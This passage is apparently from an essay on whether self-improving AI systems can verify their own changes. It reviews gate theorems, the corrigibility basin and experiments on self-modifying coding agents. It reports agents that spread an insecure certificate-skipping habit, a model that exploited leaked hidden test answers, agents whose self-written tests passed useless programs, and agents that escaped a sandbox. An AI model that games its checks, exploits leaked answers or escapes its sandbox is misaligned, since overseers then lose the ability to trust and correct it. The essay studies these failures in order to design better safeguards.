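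Christiano makes a good case that a sound agent could reasonably build a successor without a proof. But he assumes a sound seed, one that shares our values and estimates well. An agent with a bias might well favour a successor with the same bias. He also says that there is generally no adversary in AI design. That claim looks less safe after the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, in which a descendant removed the markers that its hidden detector needed.

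### A gate that always gives an answer

Most gates in use are programs that run for a while and then accept or reject a change, without demanding a proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what such a gate could guarantee. They assign the current agent p and its proposed replacement q true scores, J(p) and J(q), which may be impossible to compute. A gate is reliable if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and non-conservative if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p). They prove that no program that always halts can be both reliable and non-conservative for every p and q.

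The proof needs only a very simple score. Let J be 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. Let q be a program that contains a copy of the gate, runs it on the pair (p, q), and outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement on p or rejects one that is.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, but they extend it. A search program that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, and may read the proposer's code, can't guarantee success either. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. Hiding the gate may stop a particular attacker from writing q, but q still exists.

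These results assume that programs may run without limit and may contain the gate, and that the guarantee must cover every pair. They also assume that the gate must have both properties. A gate that rejects everything is reliable, and so is one that accepts only changes with a valid proof in a sound system, like the Gödel machine's, although Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

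With a time limit and a fixed number of proposals, both guarantees hold again. The gate runs every candidate until the limit and compares the results. The trick with q no longer works because the gate takes longer than the limit, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time.

However, the guarantees now concern the score under the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose that a benchmark has ten tasks and the first agent solves them all, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update speeds up one task and breaks another:

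| Updates accepted | Solved in time (benchmark score) | Solved too late | Never solved | Solved at all (true score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts each update correctly by its own standard, but it can't detect the loss because the lost tasks never finished within the time limit. This happens even though nobody is trying to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally rerunning the evaluation with a longer limit. Whoever sets the limit in the seed therefore also decides which losses the later gates can detect.

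### Supervisors of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a chain of AIs, each supervising the one before it, never ends in a guarantee.

Suppose a single system rewrites itself, and let P be a property of its behaviour, such as safety. A rewrite preserves P if the old and new programs both have it or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite preserves P. The proof relies on three assumptions: the result of a rewrite depends only on how the old program behaves, rewriting makes at least one program lose P, and a program that never answers anything lacks P both before and after a rewrite.

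Gumbau Mezquita then infers that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next rewrite. This doesn't follow. In the preprint's own example, P is the property of answering every input, and each rewrite leaves a program that answers at most one. So if we know a program has P, we also know it will lose P at the next rewrite. The undecidable question is whether the program has P to begin with.

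Other examples do support the stronger claim. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 1 to input 0, and each rewrite makes it answer every input n as it used to answer n + 1. The next version is then safe only if the present version answers 1 to input 1. We can't infer that from the present version being safe, and no algorithm can decide it for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita assumes that each supervisor in the chain is a fully general program that also rewrites itself in ways that can destroy the property in question. Certifying that a supervisor will keep working is then as hard as certifying the system below it, and adding another supervisor leaves the same problem one level up. A finite chain always has an uncertified supervisor at the top, and certification doesn't get easier at any level of an infinite chain.

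In the preprint, supervisors have to be general because a weaker one would miss some of what the system below can do. But a general program doesn't have to rewrite itself. The owner could freeze the top supervisor and have people examine it with separate tools. They might find it too complicated to certify, but it wouldn't change while they worked. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can, in principle, certify one fixed finite system, and that the theorems don't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe.

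### False acceptances and useful ones

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, works with error rates instead of perfect verdicts. At step n, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants two conditions to hold over an endless run:

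Σδₙ < ∞

ΣTPRₙ = ∞

The condition on δₙ keeps the total risk finite, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The condition on TPRₙ means the system never stops accepting useful changes. A gate that rejects everything would meet the first condition but not the second.

Scrivens proves a limit for gates that classify changes from a summary of their features:

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

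Here C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. As the gate gets stricter about unsafe changes, it must also reject more safe ones. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n² and β is 3/4, then TPRₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^1.5. Its sum over all n is therefore finite, so the system eventually stops improving.

The result assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate uses, that the mix of changes stays the same over time, and that the risk falls like a power of n. If the risk falls more slowly but still has a finite total, as with 1/(n ln² n), a classifier may be able to meet both conditions. Even then, it accepts few useful changes. For a million steps, with a total risk Σδₙ of 1 and the safe and unsafe changes one standard deviation apart, Scrivens calculates that ΣTPRₙ is at most about 87, compared with 500,000 for a gate that accepts half of all safe changes.

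To get around the limit, Scrivens starts from a controller already verified as safe, with a margin m. For a robot, m could be the smallest distance between its path and any obstacle in a set of scenarios. If changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the path by at most L · d, then a gate that accepts only changes smaller than m/L never accepts one that is unsafe in those scenarios, as long as L is right. But if the verification of the starting controller was wrong, the gate could keep approving unsafe controllers close to that controller.

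Scrivens also tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, using an estimate of L with a safety factor of five. All 50 tested changes inside the limit kept perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below twice its starting value. This was the test's only criterion for safety, so the result is little evidence about safety in the usual sense.

Scrivens presents the gap as one between classifying and proving, but the information the gate receives matters at least as much. In this set-up, every set of parameters is either safe or unsafe, and the two kinds overlap only in the summary the classifier uses. Someone who reads all of change 1 doesn't face that limit, although she can still make mistakes.

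### What a proof of safety rests on

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* why tests alone can't establish safety. A single example proves that a program has an exploit, but the claim that it has none covers every possible input. They cite the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

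A proof can cover every input, but Kang and Kim point out that its assurance depends on a formal theory that people have to fix in advance and that has to be consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that a harmful change is safe. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T of the kind described above can't prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may prove that T is consistent, but then someone has to ask whether the stronger theory is.

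Even a proof within T that T is consistent would give no reason to trust T, because an inconsistent T would prove every statement, including its own consistency. The reviewer that approves its own source has the same problem.

For one kind of claim, the owner can rely on a proof in T without believing everything that T proves. Suppose T proves that a program never deletes a file outside its own folder. If this were false, some particular run would delete one, and T could prove that by working through the run step by step. T would then be inconsistent. So to rely on the proof, the owner only has to believe that T is consistent, that its description of the program and the hardware is accurate, and that the proof checker works (people have found faults in proof checkers).

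Her reasons for believing that T is consistent come from outside the agent. Mathematicians have worked with the standard theory of arithmetic for more than a century without finding a contradiction. That isn't a proof, but it is enough for most people to rely on arithmetic. She has no comparable evidence about the weights of a model released last month.

### How far the theorems reach

These theorems show that a system that may turn itself into any program cannot completely certify its own changes. This limit applies to every change, so it is no reason to hold change 1 to a lower standard. The theorems also leave open how much people can learn about a particular seed. People can still prove that a given program does what they want, and they can choose a program that makes the proof easier.

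In the running example, the owner could ask whether the reviewer examines every file in the repository. Because the number of files is finite, a short separate script can answer this by comparing two lists. She could also set a time limit to make sure that each review ends. Whether the reviewer would ever approve a harmful edit is a much harder question, because the possible edits are unlimited and "harmful" has no exact definition.

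The owner can also restrict what the system may do later. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that if every self-modification has to carry a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even though it rewrites itself. She would still have to establish by other means that the rule and the checker in the seed are correct.

The undecidability results don't apply to a model with fixed weights that reads inputs of limited length, because such a model is a finite object. But nobody can test every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Evidence about the model therefore has to come from samples of its behaviour and from what people can learn by examining its internals.

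## What happens to a flaw that is present at the start

Suppose change 1 contains a flaw that nobody noticed. The agent then makes hundreds of further changes to itself, and each one could remove the flaw, leave it in place or make it worse. If later changes usually remove such flaws, the owner can accept some flaws at the start. If they don't, she should put most of her effort into the seed.

### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

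A simple model covers the possibilities. Let eₙ be the size of an error after n generations, and suppose that

eₙ₊₁ = r · eₙ + c

Each generation multiplies the old error by r and adds a new error c. With r = 1.1 and c = 0, an error of 10 grows to about 26 over ten generations. With r = 0.8, it shrinks to about 1.1. If r = 0.8 and c = 1, the error approaches 5 in the long run, whatever the seed's error was. The seed's error has a permanent effect only if r is at least 1.

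The argument that errors compound starts from the premise that later versions of a system inherit earlier flaws. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classifies the places where a self-improving system can keep or spread a change that affects safety, including the agent's saved memories and skills, the model's weights, the evaluation, the computing environment and the procedures that govern later updates. A flaw in a saved skill affects only the tasks that use the skill. But a flaw in the evaluation affects which later changes the system accepts, so it not only persists but also raises c.

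Christiano argues in *Corrigibility*, a 2017 post, that an agent will generally prefer to build successors that share its preferences. If its preferences are a distorted version of what its overseers want, the distortion will probably persist, and it may grow if each generation also copies its preferences imperfectly.

Errors don't always accumulate. *SAHOO* (2026) describes safeguards for self-improvement and a test of up to 20 improvement cycles per task. The system violated its constraints 170 times across 63 truthfulness tasks, but never in code generation or mathematics. A plausible reason for the difference is that a program can check code or a sum more easily than it can check whether a statement is misleading. The test is weak evidence about seeds because nobody introduced a flaw at the start and the safeguards ran throughout.

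### The basin of attraction

Christiano thinks the compounding argument does not apply to a corrigible agent, meaning one that helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Such an agent might have only a rough idea of what its overseers want, but even a rough idea should include that they want it to be more accurate. The agent will therefore try to build successors that understand them better, and those successors will do the same.

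If this is right, r is below 1 for any seed that is close enough to corrigible. Such seeds lie in a "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which a process moves towards the same place. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

He accepts that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the ravine, and that corrigibility learned from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations. He also excludes agents that accept correction only because they share their overseers' long-term values, because a slight difference in values would remove their reason to accept it.

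*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* spells out what "close enough" involves:

- The agent must be willing to change its own goals, and must stay willing after many updates. It can't use its current goals to judge the replacement, because they would always favour themselves.
- It must already care what people want.
- Its updates must make progress overall without leaving the basin on the way. This takes enough ability to contribute to a difficult research project.

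A Gödel machine fails to meet the first requirement, since it adopts a new utility function only if the old one favours the switch.

According to the basin argument, then, the seed can have many errors, but not in the part that corrects errors. Good intentions aren't enough to make that part work, because an agent that wants to improve its reviewer still can't repair a folder it never inspects.

Jeremy Gillen makes a broader version of this point in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He imagines engineers who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will quickly fix the leaks and the drag. After that, they can learn nothing more from the lake, and most of the difficulty is in working out how the ocean differs from it. For an AI system, the ocean represents its situation after it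 has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims.

Suppose a seed has ten flaws, seven of which show up in tests, and each generation fixes half of the remaining visible ones. About 6.5 flaws remain after one generation, 3.9 after three and 3.0 after ten, after which the number barely changes. In the model above, r is 0.5 for the visible flaws and 1 for the others.

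A cooperative agent could tell its developers about problems it notices in itself. Gillen expects this to help only a little, because the agent is also guessing about conditions it hasn't met yet. He adds that if developers train a model on examples of its bad behaviour, the behaviour stops, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test.

Gillen's evidence doesn't justify his conclusion that this route is nearly certain to fail. He bases the estimate on imagining flaws that tests would miss, and he admits that someone doing this could count too many implausible ones. But his claim that iteration only fixes flaws the tests can detect doesn't depend on that estimate, and experiments on current coding agents support it.

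### An insecure habit that agents passed on

Roesner and Kohno tried to get self-modifying agents into the habit of skipping HTTPS certificate checks. A program normally checks a website's certificate when it connects, to confirm that it has reached the right server. Code that skips the check usually works just as well, but someone on the network can then impersonate the server and read or alter the data.

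They used three systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite their own code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) changes itself mainly by editing the instructions it gives its coder, and a panel of language models reviews each proposed change. Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has one agent that does tasks and another that can edit the instructions of both.

Each system evolved on either a clean set of tasks or a contaminated set that encouraged the insecure code. The evolved agents then attempted ten new, neutral tasks three times each. Nothing in these tasks called for skipping the check. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 for each run.

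| System | Model | After clean tasks | After contaminated tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | Qwen3.5-397B | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 30 (one run) |
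| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |

The habit also carried over to different work. Roesner and Kohno gave contaminated agents larger tasks, such as installing a software package, in which an HTTPS connection was a minor detail. Of every 15 solutions, 10 to 15 were insecure, while none of the original agents' solutions were.

In the run behind one of the zeros, gpt-oss-120b built itself a tool that wrote insecure code by default, but it never used the tool. A later version that relied more on its own tools might have started using it, and the owner could not have foreseen this from the neutral-task results.

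Sonnet 4.5 produced no insecure solutions in the Darwin Gödel Machine but only insecure ones in SICA and Hyperagents, so a more capable model is not enough protection, and the surrounding system also matters. The Darwin Gödel Machine was originally prompted to make general improvements, not ones tailored to particular tasks, and in preliminary runs that prompt never led to the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno rewrote the prompt to encourage such tools, which they did not have to do for SICA or Hyperagents. They call this a substantial change that a real attacker couldn't make, so the Darwin Gödel Machine result shows what could happen under a different prompt.

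Some flaws were also much harder to plant than others. Attempts to add a back door mostly failed, but a flaw that makes code accept a login token without checking its signature appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system.

SICA's review panel, made up of three language-model judges with different prompts, approved the harmful changes. In the Qwen runs, all three judges endorsed making the insecure behaviour universal and objected only to complexity and a lack of testing. In the Sonnet run, the agent proposing changes called the insecure instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested making it conditional again. The panel replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the insecure instruction stayed.

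Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth judge to veto insecure proposals. In the first generation, it approved the insecure instruction, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its evaluation, and half of the neutral solutions were then insecure. In the next generation it objected, and all of the neutral solutions were secure. A dedicated security judge can evidently help, but the same benchmark scores that had misled the other judges misled this one at first.

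### Trying to evolve the habit away

To find out whether the habit would last, Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent from each system continue to evolve on other tasks. The table again shows how many of 30 neutral solutions were insecure.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The contaminated tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
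| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed against this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks had almost no effect on the flaw because they didn't penalise it. An agent that skipped the certificate check could still get full marks, so a version without the habit had no advantage. The flaw therefore survived without any code to reinsert it, which Thompson's back door needed.

The general security benchmark is more worrying, because Roesner and Kohno had added a task about certificate checks to it. Agents passed that task about half the time because its different wording didn't trigger the habit. SICA got a perfect final score on the benchmark and still wrote insecure code for all 30 neutral tasks. An owner who looked only at that score would have concluded that the agent was secure.

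The tasks that worked were designed with detailed knowledge of the flaw. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction entirely. SICA made its instruction conditional, so all 30 solutions were safe, but part of the instruction remained. The Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes still used it. Roesner and Kohno count the last two as partial removals. On the neutral tasks alone, SICA's flaw would have appeared to be completely removed.

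Going back to an earlier version may be easier than repairing a contaminated one. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), editing the initial program led to better recovery from shared failures than editing the version that had failed, though the advantage varied with the editor. This approach depends on the initial program being sound. The paper also notes that the common rule of keeping the current version whenever the gate rejects a proposal will keep a faulty version running if every proposal fails.

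The persistence results come from one agent per system, and most of the contamination results come from two runs per condition. Roesner and Kohno also assumed that each original agent was sound. In SICA and Hyperagents, the habit appeared between the first and third generations, not at the very start. But the persistence runs started from the contaminated agents, so they are a fair imitation of a flawed seed. They didn't test a flawed gate, because the fault was in the agents' coding habits and the scoring worked as intended.

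The experiments also revealed an accidental flaw that was already in the seed. In both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the working folder for certain coding tasks included a version history containing the hidden tests and the answers. Sonnet 4.5 found and used them in some preliminary runs, while older models may never have noticed them. Greater ability led the model to exploit the flaw instead of repairing it, and people had to close the leak.

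### Agents that write their own tests

A flaw in an agent's tests can be harder to remove, because the agent uses those tests to judge which changes are improvements. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each agent began with a weak program and a set of tests, and rewrote both over ten rounds. The researchers also measured the program's real score in a hidden evaluation, where the game sometimes responded differently, for example by repeating an earlier action.

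In all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's tests, yet 15 of the programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5's five programs all scored 1.00 on its tests. In the hidden evaluation, its Pong program lost every point and its program for Seaquest, where random play scored about 68, scored 0.

Part of this gap arose because the agents didn't know how the hidden games would differ. A person writing tests from the same information might have missed the differences too. But many self-tests would not have detected a useless program, which is a fault in the tests themselves.

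Sometimes the agent never found a good strategy, and sometimes it found one and then overwrote it. One DeepSeek agent reached a score of 17.6 in Breakout, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of its own tests throughout. Pu and colleagues cite separate work in which a system's acceptance scores rose as its externally measured correctness declined.

Guo and colleagues report that weaker agents tend to damage strategies they have already found, while stronger agents are more stable but still misjudge performance under changed conditions. The claim about stronger agents is well supported, but the claim about weaker agents is less clear. In a Breakout comparison with equal numbers of proposals, GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points from its peak, while the much weaker MiniMax-M2.7 lost 2.3. MiniMax's peak was lower, but both agents lost more than half of their peak score.

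They also state a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a change that does no harm, and β the chance that it accepts one that makes things worse. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that these two situations give to the same observation. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − D

If D is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90 percent, so at least one of them must be 45 percent or more. Tossing a coin gives a total of 100 percent. Improving the gate doesn't help, because the evidence barely distinguishes the two situations. A flawed seed that passes its own check almost as often as a sound one presents the same difficulty.

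The proposed remedy, SEAL, lets the agent keep its own tests but adds a fixed audit outside the agent's control. The audit compares each new version with the current one on hidden games. If the new version is clearly worse, the system keeps the current program and tests. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted its change.

In Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score of all six models tested. Gemini-3-Flash's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Two rules that constrained only the agents' own tests, such as a ban on making them easier, lowered the score for four of the six models. When the system revealed the audit's scores instead of keeping them secret, the results were worse for five models and equal for one.

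In a small comparison with equal numbers of proposals, most of SEAL's gain came from not overwriting good work, rather than from the audit being external. Unprotected agents averaged 7.7 and SEAL averaged 15.4. A gate that used the agents' own tests, but restored the old version after a rejection, averaged 13.9. The external audit had a larger advantage in the main experiment, but the number of proposals there was not equal.

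SEAL also does little against a flaw in the seed, since a fault that both versions share cancels out. In Pong, two of four models still lost every point with SEAL. An audit is also only a sample. In one run, a change passed the audit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

### Thirty-two attempts to improve a test writer

A system could also try to improve the process that writes its tests. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system in which coding agents write verifiers, programs that judge whether another agent has completed a task. They then ran 32 rounds of improvement on the system's instructions and settings, trying one edit per round. An automatic filter rejected edits tailored to particular tasks. The remaining edits had to make the verifiers agree better with the official verdicts on separate validation tasks.

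Only four edits survived:

| Rounds | Who proposed the edits | What an edit had to show | Edits kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–11 | A language model | Better average agreement, with no benchmark worse | 2 |
| 12–25 | The researchers | A gain on one benchmark larger than its usual noise, and a second run that agreed | 2, each for a single benchmark |
| 26–32 | The researchers, except for one edit | A statistically significant gain, confirmed by a second run | 0 |

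The two edits from the early rounds told agents to make each comparison as loose as possible without accepting wrong answers, and to check their output before finishing. Both sound sensible, but they are the only edits from the loop that apply to every benchmark, and they were accepted under the weakest rule, which required neither a significance test nor a second run.

It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to the stricter rules, because the edits also changed from one phase to the next, and the easy improvements may have come first. The validation sets were also small, with 19 tasks for one of the main benchmarks, so a modest but real gain could have failed the final test. The record does show that most proposed improvements fail to meet the standard when a loop requires good evidence.

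The loop also failed to catch that some verifiers were accepting attempts in which an agent's account of its actions contradicted the database. The researchers noticed this afterwards and added a rule that verifiers must go by the database when the two conflict.

Every edit in the loop depended on the official verdicts being right, so the researchers first tested them on attempts known to be correct or incorrect. Of 146 customer-service tasks, only 89 had an official verifier that rejected every incorrect attempt. On 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing received full marks. The researchers left out the faulty tasks. If they had kept them, the loop would have rewarded edits that made its verifiers approve agents that did nothing.

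### Which flaws improvement corrects

In all of these experiments, what happens to a flaw depends on how it affects the score that selects changes. A flaw that lowers the score tends to disappear, as long as the agent can find a fix and has access to the faulty part. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on SWE-bench came from fixing such flaws. They include crashes, clumsy editing tools and wrong answers to tested questions, and an owner can reasonably leave the system to fix many of them.

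Selection by score doesn't remove a flaw that has no effect on the score, which is why the insecure habit lasted through further evolution on clean tasks. An unrelated change might remove such a flaw by chance, but the owner shouldn't count on that. The same applies to a flaw that has no effect until conditions change, like the insecure tool that gpt-oss-120b built and never used.

If a flaw raises the score, the self-improvement process spreads it. This happened with both the contaminated tasks, where the flaw was deliberate, and the leaked answers, where it was accidental. More capable agents may be better at finding and exploiting such flaws.

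A system that uses a score to detect faults can't detect a fault in the score itself. It will improve steadily by a bad standard, as the Atari agents did with their own tests. The mistake in the owner's reviewer is of this kind. Skipping the review folder removes a source of rejections, so if the agent selects changes by how many edits get through, it is rewarded for keeping the mistake and has no incentive to look for it.

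## The case for exempting the first change, and the case against

The owner can't count on later changes to repair a faulty reviewer, so she has to decide how much evidence to require when she installs it. The easiest choice is to require none and exempt change 1, and some respectable arguments support this.

### Open and silent exemptions

Builders can make an exemption transparent by naming the parts they rely on but have not checked. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to sign what AI agents produce and trace who delegated the work. The method relies on four trusted components: the software that observes and signs the outputs, its private key, the registry that admits new participants, and the program that verifies the records. It treats everything else as potentially malicious. The paper also explains what follows if each trust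 assumption fails. An exemption like this is permanent unless someone commits to checking those components later.

An openly stated exemption can also have a deadline. The owner might install the reviewer today and arrange for someone to read it before change 20. *Right to History* (2026) relies on a kernel, a core program that checks and records what agents do. It openly assumes that the kernel's code is correct and leaves a machine-checked proof to future work, with no date. Readers can see what is missing, but the builders can put off the proof for as long as the system seems to work.

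A silent exemption is one that nobody has written down. In the experiments on insecure coding habits, the agents' working folder contained a version history with the hidden tests and answers. Nobody had decided to trust that folder or listed it as something to check. Silent exemptions are the worst kind, because the owner can't weigh a risk she hasn't noticed, and an auditor at change 300 wouldn't know to look there. Moser and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their theorems about gates and recommend that designers "make the limits explicit". The arguments below can support at most an open exemption.

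### Every chain of justification has to stop

The most philosophical argument for an exemption goes like this:

1. A check gives us a reason to accept something only if we have a reason to trust the check.
2. Another check could supply that reason, but it would need a reason too, and nobody can run infinitely many checks.
3. So we have to accept something without a check, and in a self-building system that may as well be change 1.

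Ludwig Wittgenstein also thought that we have to leave some things unchecked, and not merely because we can't check everything. In *On Certainty*, his last notebook, he argued that doubt and inquiry are possible only if some things are exempt from doubt. He compared these to hinges, which must stay put if the door is to turn. Philosophers now call them "hinge propositions", and a typical one is "Human beings have bodies". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein* retells his example of a pupil who keeps interrupting a lesson to question whether things exist and what words mean, and so never learns anything.

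Crispin Wright turns this idea into a theory in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). Suppose he counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. He has relied on his eyes, his memory and the books not appearing or disappearing as he counted. He could have his eyes tested, but then he would rely on them to read the results. Wright concludes that we may sometimes trust a presupposition without evidence, and he calls this an entitlement. It applies only if we have no sufficient reason to think the presupposition false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end. The inquiry must also be worth the risk, in that failing would leave us no worse off than not trying.

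The reviewer does not meet these conditions, because the owner can use the short script that compares file lists, which is much easier to trust than the reviewer. Wright allows for this case, since he holds that the regress justifies not checking only if we can't foresee reaching presuppositions safer than the ones we started with. A faulty reviewer may also be worse than having none, because without one the owner might have read the edits herself.

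A defender could reply that the script might have a bug too, so the owner has only moved the unchecked part into the script. That is true, but she is still better off. If one reviewer in ten skips a folder, and the script would independently miss this one time in twenty, both go wrong in only one case in 200. The script can be fallible as long as it is unlikely to fail in the same cases as the reviewer.

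The regress argument is more convincing for the model's weights. No short script can show that they are trustworthy, and every test samples only a tiny part of the model's behaviour. But people can run those tests with tools that the model didn't write, so the argument justifies accepting only the doubts that remain after testing.

Some philosophers would reject the comparison with hinges altogether. Moyal-Sharrock, in *Animal in Epistemology*, reads Wittgenstein's hinges as unreflective ways of acting that look like beliefs only once someone puts them into words. On this reading, hinges end the regress because nobody adopted them as assumptions, so a reviewer that someone designed and installed would not end it in the same way.

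Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that Wright confuses practical reasons with reasons to think something true. We may need to trust our senses to learn anything, but this need is no evidence that they are reliable. The objection is weaker against exempting the first change than against Wright, because the owner does face a practical decision. A need to start work today may be a good enough reason to switch the reviewer on, but it does not justify telling a customer that changes 2 to n are verified.

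Wright distinguishes between trusting that something is true and acting on the assumption that it is. Someone who only acts on the assumption can stay undecided about it, but can't then rationally believe the conclusions that depend on it. The owner could likewise use the reviewer's verdicts to decide which edits go in, while treating every approval as provisional until someone has examined change 1.

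### Where calibration chains end

A more concrete defence of the exemption draws on measurement. A shop tests its scale with a reference weight, a laboratory compares that weight with a better one, and the chain ends at the definition of the kilogram, which nobody tests. On this view, if engineers accept an untested starting point in measurement, they should accept one in software too.

*Grading the Graders* includes conventional standards like these among its three endpoints for a chain of verification. Its mathematics checker ends at a program that solves equations symbolically, and its medical checker ends at the recorded facts of each case. It rules out ending at another language model, which it calls a "sibling generator", because a second model, though separate from the one that gave the answer, may make the same mistakes.

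By this standard, the owner can't stop at change 1. The unit can end the chain because it is a definition and can't be wrong, but the reviewer can be wrong about whether an edit is harmful. She could define a good edit as whatever the reviewer approves. The reviewer would then never be wrong, but its approval would no longer indicate whether an edit has bugs.

*Grading the Graders* acknowledges that even a proper endpoint, a program that decides a property exactly, can be checking the wrong property. The script that compares file lists can show that the reviewer opened every file, but not that the reviewer knew what to look for.

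### Rules that came later

Another argument for the exemption is that a rule applies only to what people do after it exists. The gate's rule did not exist when change 1 went in, so change 1 broke no rule and the owner has nothing to enforce.

The arguments for exempting change 1 are right about whether it was permitted, but the owner wants to know whether it is sound. Retroactive laws are unfair because people can't obey a rule that doesn't exist yet. Checking change 1 punishes no one, and a mistake in it affects later verdicts whether or not it broke a rule at the time.

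Applying new rules to old work is also practical. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that keeps its engineering rules in the same file as its requirements and design. One of its tools tests a proposed rule on earlier versions of the file and reports that the rule is either safe or "over-constrained". The tool assumes the earlier versions were sound, so if one fails, the failure counts against the rule. This helps people avoid rules that are too strict, but sometimes the old version was bad and the new rule is the first to detect it.

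Defenders of the exemption can reasonably reply that a project would never get anything done if every stricter rule reopened all its earlier decisions. The owner can limit the work by rechecking only the changes that later verdicts depend on. Old documentation edits can stay as they are if no verdict relies on them, but the function that runs the tests needs another review, however old it is.

Running today's reviewer on change 1 would not settle the matter, because the reviewer is an inherited check. The owner can instead apply the same rule with a separate tool.

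### Seeds that people wrote

The next argument is that the seed doesn't need a gate because people wrote it and understand what they write, so their understanding can replace the missing check. On this view, gates are for code that a machine produces faster than anyone can read.

People often did not write the seed themselves. Nobody wrote the model's weights line by line, and in the running example the agent wrote change 1. For Nidus, a human architect supplied the requirements and the main design decisions, while agents from three model families (Claude, Gemini and Codex) delivered a system of 100,000 lines.

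If people wrote the seed, their authorship is evidence that it is sound, and the owner should weigh it like any other evidence. Suppose 10 percent of seeds start out flawed, and a careful author who rereads her work catches 60 percent of serious flaws. Out of 1,000 seeds, 40 flawed ones would get past her along with the 900 sound ones, so her review lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent. An outside check that catches 90 percent would lower it to 1.1 percent, so her word alone is weaker evidence than such a check would give for later changes.

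People also overlook things that simple rules catch. In a small study of fictional medical cases, *Grading the Graders* reports that a hand-written rule flagged three diagnoses that went beyond the evidence, including one that a human reviewer had marked correct. We can't infer much from three cases about how often this happens. Still, the rule only checked whether the necessary information was there, a dull task that a tired reader might well skip.

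Defenders of the exemption can point out that only a person can notice that a rule is pointless or that the important rule is missing. This seems right to me in principle for specifications, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that human attention now belongs there. But the paper also describes the code that protects the specifications as ordinary code and the weaker link in its design. If the owner records who read change 1, for how long, and what they were looking for, that record is evidence for the change, and she no longer needs to call it exempt.

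### Systems too weak to do harm

A more practical argument is that an early system has little ability to do serious harm, and by the time it can, it will have gates. A flaw in change 1 therefore matters less than one in change 300.

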